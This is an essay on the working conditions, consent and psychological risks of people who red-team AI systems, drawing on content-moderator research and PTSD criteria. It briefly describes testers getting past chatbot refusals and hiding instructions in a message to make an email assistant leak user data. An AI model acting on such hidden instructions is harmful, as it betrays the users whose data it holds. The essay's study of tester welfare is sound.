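# The welfare and informed consent of people who red-team AI systems

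## Who red-teams AI systems and what they are exposed to

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully, to find and fix its weaknesses. Red teamers may be employees, invited experts, contractors, crowdworkers or volunteers. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for staged break-ins to their own systems. With AI that generates text or images, much of the attack is ordinary conversation. Testers ask for material such as racist abuse or encouragement to suicide, and they are often the first to read the result when the system complies.

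Some developers acknowledge that this can hurt the tester. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's account of its work with outside red teamers, which lists "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent" among the things they need. Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely, understanding what will happen and what the risks are, and can withdraw. When universities and hospitals do research on people, they add a second safeguard by having an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, examine the study before it starts. It is unsettled how far either safeguard applies to red teamers and how large the risk to them is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work.

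### One cycle of the work

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, uses a hypothetical case in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) to show the order of steps in a red-teaming exercise. A social media service with a young audience wants to add a chatbot but worries that it will produce material promoting eating disorders. The team first agrees on a definition of the harm, collects examples that fall inside and outside it, and reads about the harm. It then invents users, including a child who comes across the material while asking about food and exercise, and a child who is already ill and uses code words to look for it.

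The testers write requests as these children might, using several tactics to get past the chatbot's refusals. A language model then turns their requests into 10,000 variants. In Ofcom's case, software does an initial sort of the answers, though in many exercises people read them all. The team reports to management what share of the attempts succeeded and which kinds of request got through. The service adds filters before launch. Ofcom recommends testing again after every major change to a model.

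Red teamers can be exposed to harmful material before the model produces anything. Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may first have to study a hate group closely enough to write like a member. Once testing begins, skilled testers see worse material than unskilled ones, whose failed attempts mostly produce refusals. Testers also have to read the output closely, because scoring it means deciding how bad it is. Handshake, a firm that supplies red teamers to AI laboratories, asks them in its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer (LLM Generalist)* (2026) to score answers against severity scales and to document what they tried, why, and what it revealed.

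Pendse and colleagues call this loop "interactional labour", because the tester plays a malicious user and draws the harmful material out of the model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary people who run into a failure by accident. For some harms, the tester has to write as someone in distress.

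### The kinds of red teamer and their terms of work

Gillespie and colleagues, four researchers at Microsoft, treat red teaming as labour as well as a test method, and ask who does it and on what terms. Their essay draws on their earlier studies of related work and reports no new data, so it is better evidence that a working arrangement exists than of how common it is.

Large companies keep salaried red teams. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Other staff sometimes join in. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image generator, lists "recruited internal participants" alongside the company's specialist teams. But salaried staff can be a small part of the workforce. According to Ofcom, Meta hired 350 red teamers for its Llama 2 model, of whom about 20 formed the internal team.

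Developers also invite outside experts. OpenAI brought in 50 before it released GPT-4 in 2023, each for 10 to 40 hours over six months. Later that year it set up a standing network of specialists. Larger volumes of work go to vendors, which supply workers to technology companies, or to crowdworkers, who take on small tasks through an online platform. OpenAI (2025) used both members of its network and red teamers from the vendor Scale AI to test image generation in its 4o model. In an early project, Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers try to make its models misbehave and collected nearly 40,000 prompts from them in eight months. The workers had no special training, and they also rated how harmful the models' answers were.

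Bounty hunters earn a reward for each flaw they find. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, recruited them through an agency called HackerOne and gave them about a hundred descriptions of forbidden images to try to obtain. A member of Snap's AI safety team, quoted by Ofcom, said many of them knew little about AI and succeeded through creativity and persistence.

Volunteers red-team AI systems at public events. The best-known event took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, where over 2,000 volunteers tried to get harmful content out of leading language models. The organisers had removed much of the technical barrier, so novices and even children took part alongside security consultants and doctoral students. The organisers had therapists on call because some answers might upset people. Nobody used them, which the organisers took as a sign that the event had been safe. Gillespie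 and colleagues object that stigma, or not knowing that help exists, also keeps people away from therapists. They are right that the lack of visits does little to show the event was safe, but it isn't evidence of harm either.

The terms differ a good deal between these groups. In the table below, entries in plain type are based on the accounts by Gillespie and colleagues, Pendse and colleagues, Ofcom and the companies. Entries in italics are inferences from the form of the arrangement, and no survey supports them.

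| Kind of red teamer | Control over tasks | Refusing a task | Health cover | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff | *The employer sets the tasks* | May be impossible in practice | Counselling programme at some companies; *normal employee benefits* | Non-disclosure agreements and company norms |
| Invited experts | The developer names priority topics; testers choose tactics | *Can decline the invitation* | *Their own* | The developer encourages or requires confidentiality |
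| Vendor contractors and crowdworkers | *The client and the vendor set the tasks* | *Possible on paper, at the risk of losing the work* | Often none from the company whose system they test | The same, *with the vendor's contract on top* |
| Bounty hunters | The programme lists targets; *hunters pick among them* | *Free to stop, and then earn nothing* | *Their own* | *Depends on the programme's rules* |
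| Volunteers | *Free choice within the event's rules* | *Can walk away* | Whatever the organisers provide | *Looser, since the event is public* |

Red teamers who are employees have a stable job and perhaps a counselling line, but may be unable to refuse a request from their employer. Volunteers can leave, but have nobody to call on for support a month later. Contractors seem to be worst off in both job security and freedom to refuse. Handshake, for example, makes tolerance of the material a condition of the job, though it adds that support is available. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid workers to reveal specified information about their work, can bind staff and contractors alike. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but NDAs can also hide working conditions, as Gillespie and colleagues note from the history of content moderation. This secrecy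 helps explain why outsiders know so little about red teamers.

### Disturbing material and technical material

Much of what developers call red teaming does not expose testers to upsetting material. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide Microsoft's red-teaming operations into security and safety. Security testers might, for example, hide instructions in a message to make an email assistant leak a user's data. Safety testers try to get a model to produce hate speech or content involving violence, self-harm or child abuse. In 2021 the team worked mainly on security, but safety has since become a growing share of its work.

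Red teamers also test whether models give out dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and this testing features prominently in current safety documents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes outside testers who covered a variety of domains "with a focus on catastrophic risk". Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports internal and external red teaming of the safeguards against cyber misuse. A biologist who checks whether a model will supply a missing laboratory step reads technical prose, which may endanger the public but is unlikely to stay with the reader as an image of a mutilated body might. This is a judgement based on the nature of the material, and nobody seems to have measured the difference in red teamers.

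The distinction is clearer between tasks than between people. Handshake's recruits, for example, cover chemical and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, persuasion, self-harm, child safety and "over-companionship" in one job, and the company warns of "regular and deliberate exposure to harmful content" in its advertisement. A company's total number of red teamers is therefore not a reliable measure of how many of them see disturbing material.

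Ofcom noted in 2024 that making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in the UK, even for a tester, so red-teamers could not test directly whether a model would produce it. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, suggested testing separately whether a model will produce pornography and whether it will depict children, then inferring whether it could produce CSAM. Testers who follow this advice should not see CSAM, though they still have to think about it throughout the working day.

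### Who does the work in 2026, and in which media

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card or model card that reports how it tested the model. The 2026 cards show that people still red-team models in several media, alongside extensive automated testing. For text, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on difficult requests that came partly from "adversarial human red-teaming", and describes software attackers that probe the model over many turns. OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.6*, lists expert humans and external testers as well as more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated attacks.

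Voice models expose red teamers to new kinds of material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), internal and external red teamers tested a speaking model in several languages, on subjects that included self-harm, emotional reliance and voices that sound like a child's. The first round took place before the model had received any safety training, so the testers were working with a model that had not yet been taught to refuse. They completed two more rounds as the safeguards improved. OpenAI does not say how many red teamers took part or on what terms they worked.

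According to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, specialist teams outside the group that built the model do the human red teaming for video, and automated red teaming complements their work. 10a Labs, an outside firm that serves AI developers, advertised under the title *AI Red Teamer* for people to attack language, image and video models by hand and by script. Ofcom observed that audio and video take longer to review than a paragraph or a single picture because one request can yield several minutes of sound or many frames. The same number of attempts can therefore expose red teamers to the material for longer.

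Testing of still images may be moving the other way, toward automation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reported an automated evaluation covering sexual content, gore, self-harm and other categories, and described no human red team. People may still have viewed the images. Automated tests can also rely on earlier human work. In 2025, for example, OpenAI turned thousands of its red teamers' conversations about 4o image generation into an automated test set.

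System cards contain little information about contracts, so job advertisements are more useful here. The Handshake post, dated 10 September 2026, advertises a contract role in Seattle for 40 hours a week, covering text, images, voice and AI agents. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* offers part-time work as an independent contractor, for at least 16 hours a week, with "intentional exposure to explicit content". Mercor, a company that finds workers for AI laboratories, was looking in August for English and Swedish speakers to do adversarial testing on contract. Canada's official job bank listed that post as Mercor's *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), so a count of red teamers by official job title would have missed it. Advertisements show what firms are looking for, which is weaker evidence than a count of the people they employ. Still, these posts suggest that red teaming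 is more than an occasional duty of well-protected engineers.

### Why content moderators are the usual comparison

A content moderator reviews material posted online and decides whether it breaks the law or a platform's rules. Gillespie and colleagues find the categories of material "strikingly similar" to those in red teaming: graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, and child abuse. They also see a similar history. Social media companies first had their own engineers judge the material and later moved much of the work to outside contractors, often abroad, under NDAs. The comparison is useful because researchers have studied moderators for years, and moderators have sued their employers over psychological injury. There is no comparable record for red teamers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, still listed as open questions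 how to study the recruitment of red teamers and how to protect them from harm.

A moderator receives what other people have posted, while a red teamer has to provoke harmful content. The amount of material can also differ, which gets less attention. Moderators often screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, according to research reviewed by Pendse and colleagues. Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers wrote an average of about 120 prompts each over eight months. Findings about moderators may apply poorly to someone with that workload, or to a volunteer who spends an afternoon red-teaming at a conference. A contractor who red-teams 40 hours a week has a workload much closer to a moderator's.

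## How looking at harmful material for work can cause illness

Some people whose jobs involve reading a lot about rape and other violence develop the same symptoms as people who lived through an attack, even though the reading puts them in no physical danger. The best-known diagnosis is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which requires a qualifying traumatic exposure and lasting symptoms. The symptoms fall into four groups: intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, more negative beliefs and moods, and hyperarousal, which means being constantly on guard and easily startled.

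*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona in 2022. She had no psychiatric history and had spent five years as a content moderator, viewing material that included sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had had daily panic attacks, along with insomnia, vivid nightmares and intrusive images from her work. She distrusted her surroundings and was intensely afraid for her son's safety. Psychological treatment and the antidepressant sertraline helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted. The timing of her symptoms and the resemblance between her fears and what she had seen are consistent with the job having made her ill, though a single case cannot prove it.

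### How exposure turns into symptoms

People learn some of their fears by watching what happens to others. In *I've Seen Enough*, a study of content moderators, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who avoids a junction after seeing a serious car accident there on television. This kind of learning protects people. It engages the amygdala, a part of the brain central to learning fear, much as a direct threat does. Danger to others leads to lasting illness less often than danger to oneself, but moderators see a great deal of it.

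In *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, Woodhams and Duran (2024) try to explain why some of this material comes back to mind. They write about analysts, their term for people who work with records of other people's trauma, such as crime analysts and content moderators. Their model is a theory based on earlier research, with no new data. It starts from the psychologists Anke Ehlers and David Clark's 2000 account of PTSD, in which the central problem is that a past event feels like a present threat.

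Part of the explanation is how people store the memory. A memory rich in sights and sounds, but with little information about when and where it belongs, is easily triggered by accident. An analyst who reviews material about an assault in a nightclub was never there, so the memory has no clear place in her own life story. Months later, a night out may bring it back as an intrusive memory, an unwanted thought or image that comes to mind without effort. Written material can also cause intrusive memories, because readers form mental images of what they read, sometimes based on places they know.

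Psychologists can produce intrusive memories in healthy volunteers by showing them a distressing film. Clark and Mackay (2015), in *Mental Imagery and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, report an average of about five or six such memories per person across 16 studies with 458 participants. The effects last for hours or days and decline within a week, according to *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity*, a study that used the same method. The experiments therefore show the start of the process in people who stay well. Researchers cannot ethically continue until a volunteer becomes ill, so the evidence for the later steps is weaker and comes mostly from interviews.

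In those interviews, analysts describe how the work changed their beliefs. Someone who reads hundreds of crime reports learns that assaults happen in homes, offices, taxis and parks, to victims of every kind, and may conclude that danger is everywhere. Some analysts came to see all men as potential sexual predators, or other parents as potential abusers. Pendse and colleagues also cite moderators who wondered whether being able to do the job meant that something was wrong with them.

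Avoidance then prolongs the fear. Analysts have told researchers that they lock windows, carry their keys in their hand and stay away from situations like those in their cases. These precautions bring relief but prevent people from learning that the situation is usually harmless. Some research finds that trying not to think about the material makes intrusive thoughts more frequent. Other studies suggest that people can forget things by suppressing them, and Woodhams and Duran leave the question open.

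It is also unclear whether thinking hard about the material, which red teamers must do to score the output, protects people. Ehlers and Clark argue that analysing an event gives the memory some context and makes it less likely to intrude. But in an experiment that Woodhams and Duran cite, context increased intrusive memories, perhaps because it supplied more cues that could bring them back. Woodhams and Duran list deep engagement as a probable risk. They also expect more harm from material that combines sound with pictures and from long or repeated viewing, and less harm when people know what is coming. Red teamers usually do know, because they asked for the material, but nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

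### Overlapping names for the harm

Researchers use at least five terms for what can happen to people in these jobs. The table gives their usual meanings.

| Term | What it describes | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Intrusive memories, avoidance, changed beliefs and mood, hyperarousal | A traumatic event, with rules about what kind of exposure qualifies |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Almost the same symptoms as PTSD | Exposure to other people's trauma |
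| Vicarious trauma | A lasting change in beliefs about oneself, other people and the world | Exposure to other people's trauma, usually over a long period |
| Compassion fatigue | Exhaustion and a reduced ability to feel for others | Caring for people who suffer |
| Burnout | Exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little | Prolonged stress in any job |

Only PTSD is a formal diagnosis in the US manual, and the boundaries between the other terms are loose. The psychologist Charles Figley, who did much to popularise "compassion fatigue", put "secondary traumatic stress" in the subtitle of his 1995 book on compassion fatigue. Some writers use "vicarious trauma" for the exposure itself, as in *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor*. Secondary traumatic stress and PTSD overlap so much that one person can have both. A moderator with the full set of symptoms may meet the criteria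 for PTSD, while someone with less exposure may have secondary traumatic stress alone.

Burnout is easier to distinguish because it can occur without exposure to disturbing material. A red teamer with an impossible quota could burn out while testing a model for leaks of customer data. The same person may have several of these problems, often together with depression or anxiety. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies measured the same thing.

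### Investigators, analysts and journalists

Most people who experience a potentially traumatic event do not develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues cite a rate of 4.0%. *Work-related adverse events leaving their mark*, a study of Dutch gynaecologists, reports that about 80% of people in the Netherlands experience at least one traumatic event in their lives and 7.4% have PTSD at some point. Neither PTSD rate comes from people who face disturbing material every working day.

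Police officers and forensic examiners who investigate CSAM come closer. According to *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for these investigations, Bourke and Craun found high to severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress in about 25% of more than 600 US personnel. Woodhams and Duran give the same percentage, citing a different study, and add that 13% of a group of Canadian lawyers had PTSD over an eight-month period. Investigators and lawyers can also meet victims or offenders, so viewing or reading the material may not be the only cause of their symptoms. Forensic scientists who went to the scene reported more secondary traumatic stress than those who stayed in the laboratory, although both groups had moderate levels.

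The most detailed of these studies casts doubt on the idea that the amount of material viewed causes the harm. In *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023) surveyed 500 investigators, examiners and other US criminal justice staff online between July and December 2021. About 39% of them viewed CSAM on more than half the days in a typical month. They answered short questionnaires on depression and anxiety, post-traumatic symptoms and well-being, and the researchers looked for a dose-response relation, in which more exposure goes with more severe symptoms.

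The study found almost no links between exposure and symptoms. Years spent on such cases, days of viewing per month and the number of still images were all unrelated to symptoms. The exception the researchers report is that people who often saw violence beyond the sexual assault itself had slightly more post-traumatic symptoms. This link was weak, with a β of 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their results also include a link of about the same size between viewing at least 5,000 videos a month and depression or anxiety, but they leave it out of their conclusions. Both links could be due to chance, because the study made about 50 comparisons between exposure and health, and chance alone would produce two or three results that strong.

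Working conditions had clearer links with health. People with more control over the work they received had less depression and anxiety (β = −0.19) and fewer post-traumatic symptoms (β = −0.16). People who more often learned how their cases ended also did better. If the same holds for red teaming, a contractor who cannot choose tasks and never hears whether the developer fixed the flaw would be worse off than an employee who sees the same material. This is an inference from police work, and even there it is uncertain which way the effect runs, because people who feel unwell may also feel less in control.

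The study is weaker as evidence that heavy exposure is safe. Mitchell and colleagues recruited volunteers through conferences, a mailing list and training courses, and questioned them only once, so they were unlikely to reach people who had become ill enough from the work to leave. Police officers may also be reluctant to admit to symptoms. The questions on post-traumatic symptoms referred to any stressful experience in the past month, which need not have involved CSAM. The study reports average scores but no rate of PTSD. Woodhams and Duran, drawing on other surveys of people who investigate crimes against children, still count heavy exposure among the risk factors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that civilian moderators may be less resilient than police officers.

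Journalists also cover other people's suffering, not always in person. Tyson and Wild (2021), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Symptoms among Journalists Repeatedly Covering COVID-19 News*, compared journalists who repeatedly covered the pandemic with colleagues who worked on other stories (120 people in all). The COVID-19 group had more distress and more PTSD symptoms, but not more depression. The difference in PTSD symptoms was moderate, with group membership accounting for about 8% of the variation. Many of these journalists were also living with the danger they reported on, unlike most red teamers, and the study is a poor guide to the effects of violent footage.

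### What DSM-5 counts as exposure

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, defines most disorders by their symptoms, but a diagnosis of PTSD also requires a qualifying exposure. Criterion A requires exposure to "actual or threatened death, serious injury, or sexual violence" in at least one of four ways. The person may experience the event (A1), witness it in person (A2), learn that it happened to a close relative or friend (A3), or have "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of the traumatic event(s)" (A4). The manual's examples of A4 are first responders who collect human remains and police officers who repeatedly encounter details of child abuse.

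A note to A4 excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures unless it is work-related. According to Pai, Suris and North (2017), in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*, this restriction addresses a gap in the previous edition of the DSM, which did not say whether watching an event on television counted as witnessing it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers could therefore treat almost anyone in the United States as exposed, and they reported "probable PTSD" in 4% of the population, or about 11 million people.

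The note's restriction to paid or professional duty has critics, because people who see horrors outside work also report symptoms. *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, a study of Israelis after the attacks of 7 October 2023, found that the odds of PTSD rose by about 26% with each step up in the number of gory videos people had watched. Some of them may have watched more because they were already distressed. Still, nothing suggests that such material harms people only when they view it for work.

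Content moderators qualify when they repeatedly see records of real violence. Employees and contractors who red-team AI systems also qualify as far as the medium goes. Volunteers are a harder case, since a clinician would have to decide whether an afternoon of unpaid testing at a conference is "work-related". The exposure would also have to be repeated or extreme.

### Whether generated material qualifies

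Red teamers also face a difficulty that moderators mostly do not, because A4 may not cover material that a model generates. A4 refers to details of "the traumatic event(s)", and the death, injury or sexual violence must be actual or threatened. When a model writes a story about torture or draws a mutilated body, there may have been no such event. The wording of Criterion A, which Veterans Affairs Canada's *Posttraumatic stress disorder* (2025) reproduces in full, does not mention generated or fictional material, and no court, professional body or study seems to have settled whether such material counts.

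A strict reader would say that an invented scene does not meet the criterion, which refers to events. DSM-5 also narrowed the definition of trauma because critics thought the old one was too inclusive. Others interpret A4 more broadly. In their *Reply to Van Overmeire*, Tyson and Wild argue that repeatedly reporting on or editing news of suffering meets Criterion A. But the suffering in the news was real, so even this reading does not cover an invented scene.

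Some generated material involves real victims. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff point out in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that people use AI to alter photographs of real children and to make new images of known abuse victims. Some early image models were also trained on a dataset that contained links to CSAM. A red teamer who obtains a disturbing image often cannot tell whether it is based on a real person or event. Red teamers may also study real material to prepare for a test, and that exposure could qualify even if the model's output did not.

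Experiments give little support for the idea that people react only mildly to things that never happened, which makes the strict reading matter more. Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, recorded brain activity and pupil size while 109 people viewed standard photographs, including some of injuries and mutilation, and AI-generated counterparts. The generated pictures produced largely the same pattern of response, though it was generally weaker. Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, found that ratings of generated images of accidents, injuries and violence followed the usual pattern for photographs, with more negative images arousing people more. They had kept some images that looked plainly artificial.

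Gilbert and colleagues did not tell participants where the pictures came from, but a red teamer always knows, and that knowledge might soften the effect. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, told 30 people that some photographs of real faces were fakes, and the smiles in those photographs then seemed less positive. But reactions to smiles are a poor guide to reactions to mutilated bodies. Psychologists also use openly fictional material to produce intrusive memories in the laboratory. The experiment planned in *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories* uses a scene from the feature film *Irréversible* and a road-safety advertisement, and participants are told beforehand what the scenes contain. Pendse and colleagues cite red teamers who reported nightmares and intrusive thoughts although they knew they were dealing with a machine.

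Psychiatrists have faced a similar problem with people who develop post-traumatic symptoms about their own psychotic experiences, in which the threat may have existed only in their minds. *Narrowing the focus on the assessment of psychosis-related PTSD*, a systematic review, found that researchers had no uniform definition of such cases, and supported putting more weight on the symptoms and less on the event. The comparison is imperfect because a patient may believe the threat is real and a red teamer does not.

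A large Dutch survey also suggests that the DSM-5 exposure rule does not mark off a distinct illness. In *Revisiting the exposure criterion for PTSD*, Van Duinkerken, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 72,851 people who still felt affected by an event they had experienced during the pandemic. Symptoms grouped together in the same way whether or not the event met the rule. Probable PTSD was more common after events that met it (16.54%) than after events that did not (9.05%), so the events that meet the rule are more harmful on average. But the events that did not meet it were mostly illness and bereavement, and the survey did not cover disturbing material on a screen.

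A red teamer who does not meet Criterion A can still be ill. Depression and anxiety disorders have no comparable exposure rule, and a clinician can diagnose an adjustment disorder after almost any kind of stressful experience. Insomnia and distress can make someone's life worse even without a diagnosis. The wording of A4 is more likely to matter when a red teamer seeks compensation for PTSD or when a researcher decides whom to count as having it.

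## How many content moderators are ill, and what predicts it

Surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of working content moderators have moderate to severe psychological distress. The number with a psychiatric disorder is much less certain, because most researchers have relied on questionnaires. A person who scores above a questionnaire's clinical cut-off probably has a disorder, but a diagnosis takes a clinician. When Gauthier and colleagues gave 19 US moderators both a PTSD questionnaire and a clinical interview, five scored above the cut-off and one met the criteria for the diagnosis.

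### Two surveys of psychological distress

Ruth Spence and her colleagues at Middlesex University in London ran two of the main surveys. Both used the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so the maximum is 40. Scores up to 10 are in the non-clinical range, 13 or more suggests clinical depression, and 25 or more means severe distress.

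Spence and colleagues (2024) recruited for the first survey, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by advertising through professional networks and social media and asking moderators to pass the link on. Of the 213 people who started, 188 completed the CORE-10. Scores were in the moderate-to-severe range for 34.6% and in the healthy range for only 6.9%. Slightly more than half (53.0%) were above the clinical cut-off.

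In this survey, 34.6% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress, not the 93.1% that Pendse and colleagues report. Their figure covers everyone outside the healthy range, including the 58.5% whose scores fell between healthy and moderate. About 40% of the sample scored outside the healthy range but below the clinical cut-off, so their scores are no reason to think they had a disorder. Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, make a smaller error with the same data, reporting that over half of the moderators scored 13 or more, when 47.6% did.

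Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of the company's roughly 200 moderators, 160 took part, anonymously and without pay.

| | Spence and colleagues | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Open link, passed on by participants | One company, 80% response |
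| Most common location | Europe | Asia |
| Average age | 34 | 30 |
| Average time in the job | 52 months | 21 months |
| Saw distressing material daily | 40.8% | 28.7% |
| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Between healthy and moderate | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| Moderate to severe | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| 13 or more, suggesting depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |

The second survey is the better guide to how common distress is, at least in one workforce. People who suffer from their work have more reason to answer a survey about it, and nobody knows how many moderators saw the first survey's link and ignored it. In the second survey, roughly 40 of the company's moderators did not answer, so the share of the workforce with moderate to severe distress could be anywhere from 19.5%, if all of them were well, to 39.5%, if all of them were unwell.

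Less self-selection may explain the company's lower rate, but its moderators were also younger and newer to the job, and fewer of them saw distressing material every day. Company staff sent out the survey link, which may have made some people guarded in their answers. Other researchers cannot check the data because the company does not want them shared.

Both rates look high compared with those of other groups. In a study of students that Spence and DeMarco cite, 17.2% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. They also cite an average of 4.7 in a general-population sample of 535 adults, compared with 10.7 among the company's moderators. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of African moderators, gives a general-population average of 9.9, which would put the company's moderators only slightly above average. The lower figure is more plausible, because if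 the average adult scored 9.9, a large part of the population would be above a cut-off meant to separate patients from everyone else.

### PTSD by questionnaire and by interview

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, used separate questionnaires for PTSD, depression, physical symptoms, and alcohol and cannabis use, because a general distress score does not show which of these problems a person has. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the researchers, had no role in the design or analysis.

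The first survey reached 166 moderators, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, through contractors of a large technology company. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. They reported about 13 intrusive memories from work in the previous two weeks, or nearly one a day. Nearly half (48.5%) scored above the cut-off for depression, 68.7% had at least moderate physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach trouble, and 18.3% drank at a hazardous level.

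The PTSD rate among moderators in the paper is 25.9%, or 43 of all 166 participants. The paper also gives a rate of 47.8%, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying traumatic event. One passage mistakenly gives this higher figure as the rate for the whole sample.

Even the 25.9% is hard to interpret. The questionnaire covers trauma from any part of life, so some of the 43 may have had symptoms from an accident or assault unrelated to their job. The questionnaire may also have missed some cases. About two-thirds of the participants moderated material showing child abuse, which can qualify under Criterion A4, yet only 90 of the 166 reported a qualifying event, perhaps because some moderators did not think of their work as trauma.

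The US part of the study was much smaller but more thorough. It compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technology support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Trained interviewers, supervised by licensed psychologists, assessed everyone twice, three months apart. The table shows the results of the first assessment.

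| | 19 moderators | 26 technology workers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD cut-off (questionnaire) | 5 (26.3%) | 4 (15.4%) |
| Current PTSD (interview) | 1 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Above the depression cut-off (questionnaire) | 8 (42.1%) | 8 (30.8%) |
| Current mood disorder (interview) | 3 (15.8%) | 0 |
| Major depression in the past (interview) | 11 (57.9%) | 7 (26.9%) |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms (questionnaire) | 17 (89.5%) | 13 (50.0%) |
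| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 2 (10.5%) | 10 (38.5%) |

The questionnaire and the interview gave different results partly because they measured different things. The questionnaire adds up how badly a person has felt over two weeks, and poor sleep, low mood and trouble concentrating raise the score whatever their cause. The interviewers asked specifically about traumatic material at work and symptoms related to it. They also applied the full diagnostic criteria, which require several kinds of symptoms.

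The technology workers' scores support this explanation. Four of them scored above the cut-off for PTSD and eight above the one for depression, although their work did not involve such material. These questionnaires evidently produce fairly high rates even in an ordinary office workforce. The technology workers' PTSD rate of 15.4% is therefore a closer comparison for the moderators' 26% than the general-population rates of at most 8.4% that Gauthier and colleagues used, and the difference between the moderators and the technology workers was not statistically significant.

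On the interviewers' ratings, the moderators did have more severe PTSD symptoms (d = 1.50, meaning the averages were one and a half standard deviations apart), a very large difference by the usual standards of psychology. But the moderators' average was only about 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80, and none scored above 16. Most had a few mild symptoms connected with what they had seen.

The size of the difference is also partly due to the scoring. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying exposure, and all 19 moderators had one, compared with only one of the 26 technology workers. The technology workers' average of 0.04 is consistent with one person scoring 1 and the other 25 scoring 0. The interviews are therefore good evidence that moderators have trauma symptoms related to their work, but they do not show that moderators have more trauma symptoms overall than technology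 workers. Severity did not differ significantly on the questionnaire, which allowed for trauma of any origin.

One case in 19 is compatible with a true PTSD rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 26%, so it doesn't show that PTSD is rare among moderators, or that four out of five people above the cut-off in other surveys don't have it. The finding that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder is just as uncertain, because it is based on three moderators and no one in the comparison group. By the second assessment, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression, mood disorders or physical symptoms. The difference in interviewer-rated PTSD severity remained, and one moderator still met the criteria for a diagnosis.

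Technology support workers may also be a poor baseline, because customer service is itself stressful and the comparison could therefore understate the harm that moderation does. The hazardous drinking in the comparison group suggests that these workers were not especially healthy.

People can also have serious problems without a diagnosis. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 11 people whose work exposed them to child sexual abuse material. The interviewees described intrusive thoughts set off by situations that resembled the material, and some avoided children.

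### What the questionnaires were designed for

Gonzalez and Matias, of Cornell University, examined 143 papers that test mental health questionnaires in occupations related to content moderation, and assessed 12 questionnaires that researchers might adapt for moderators. They stress that these questionnaires can show who should see a professional but cannot diagnose a disorder. A low score also does not prove that a person is well.

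Gonzalez and Matias's main objection is that the scales for secondary traumatic stress and similar conditions come from professions such as social work and therapy, where workers see a limited number of clients and can try to help them. On one scale, people rate how helpless they feel to assist their clients as they would like. A moderator who deletes hundreds of videos a shift has no clients and usually cannot do anything for the people in the videos. Gonzalez and Matias warn that using such scales unchanged could give the wrong rates, but do not predict whether the rates would be too high or too low.

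Spence and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing their own 17-item scale for secondary and vicarious trauma. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so it can rank moderators but can't show how many have the condition. Their data therefore don't establish their conclusion that moderators have high rates of secondary trauma.

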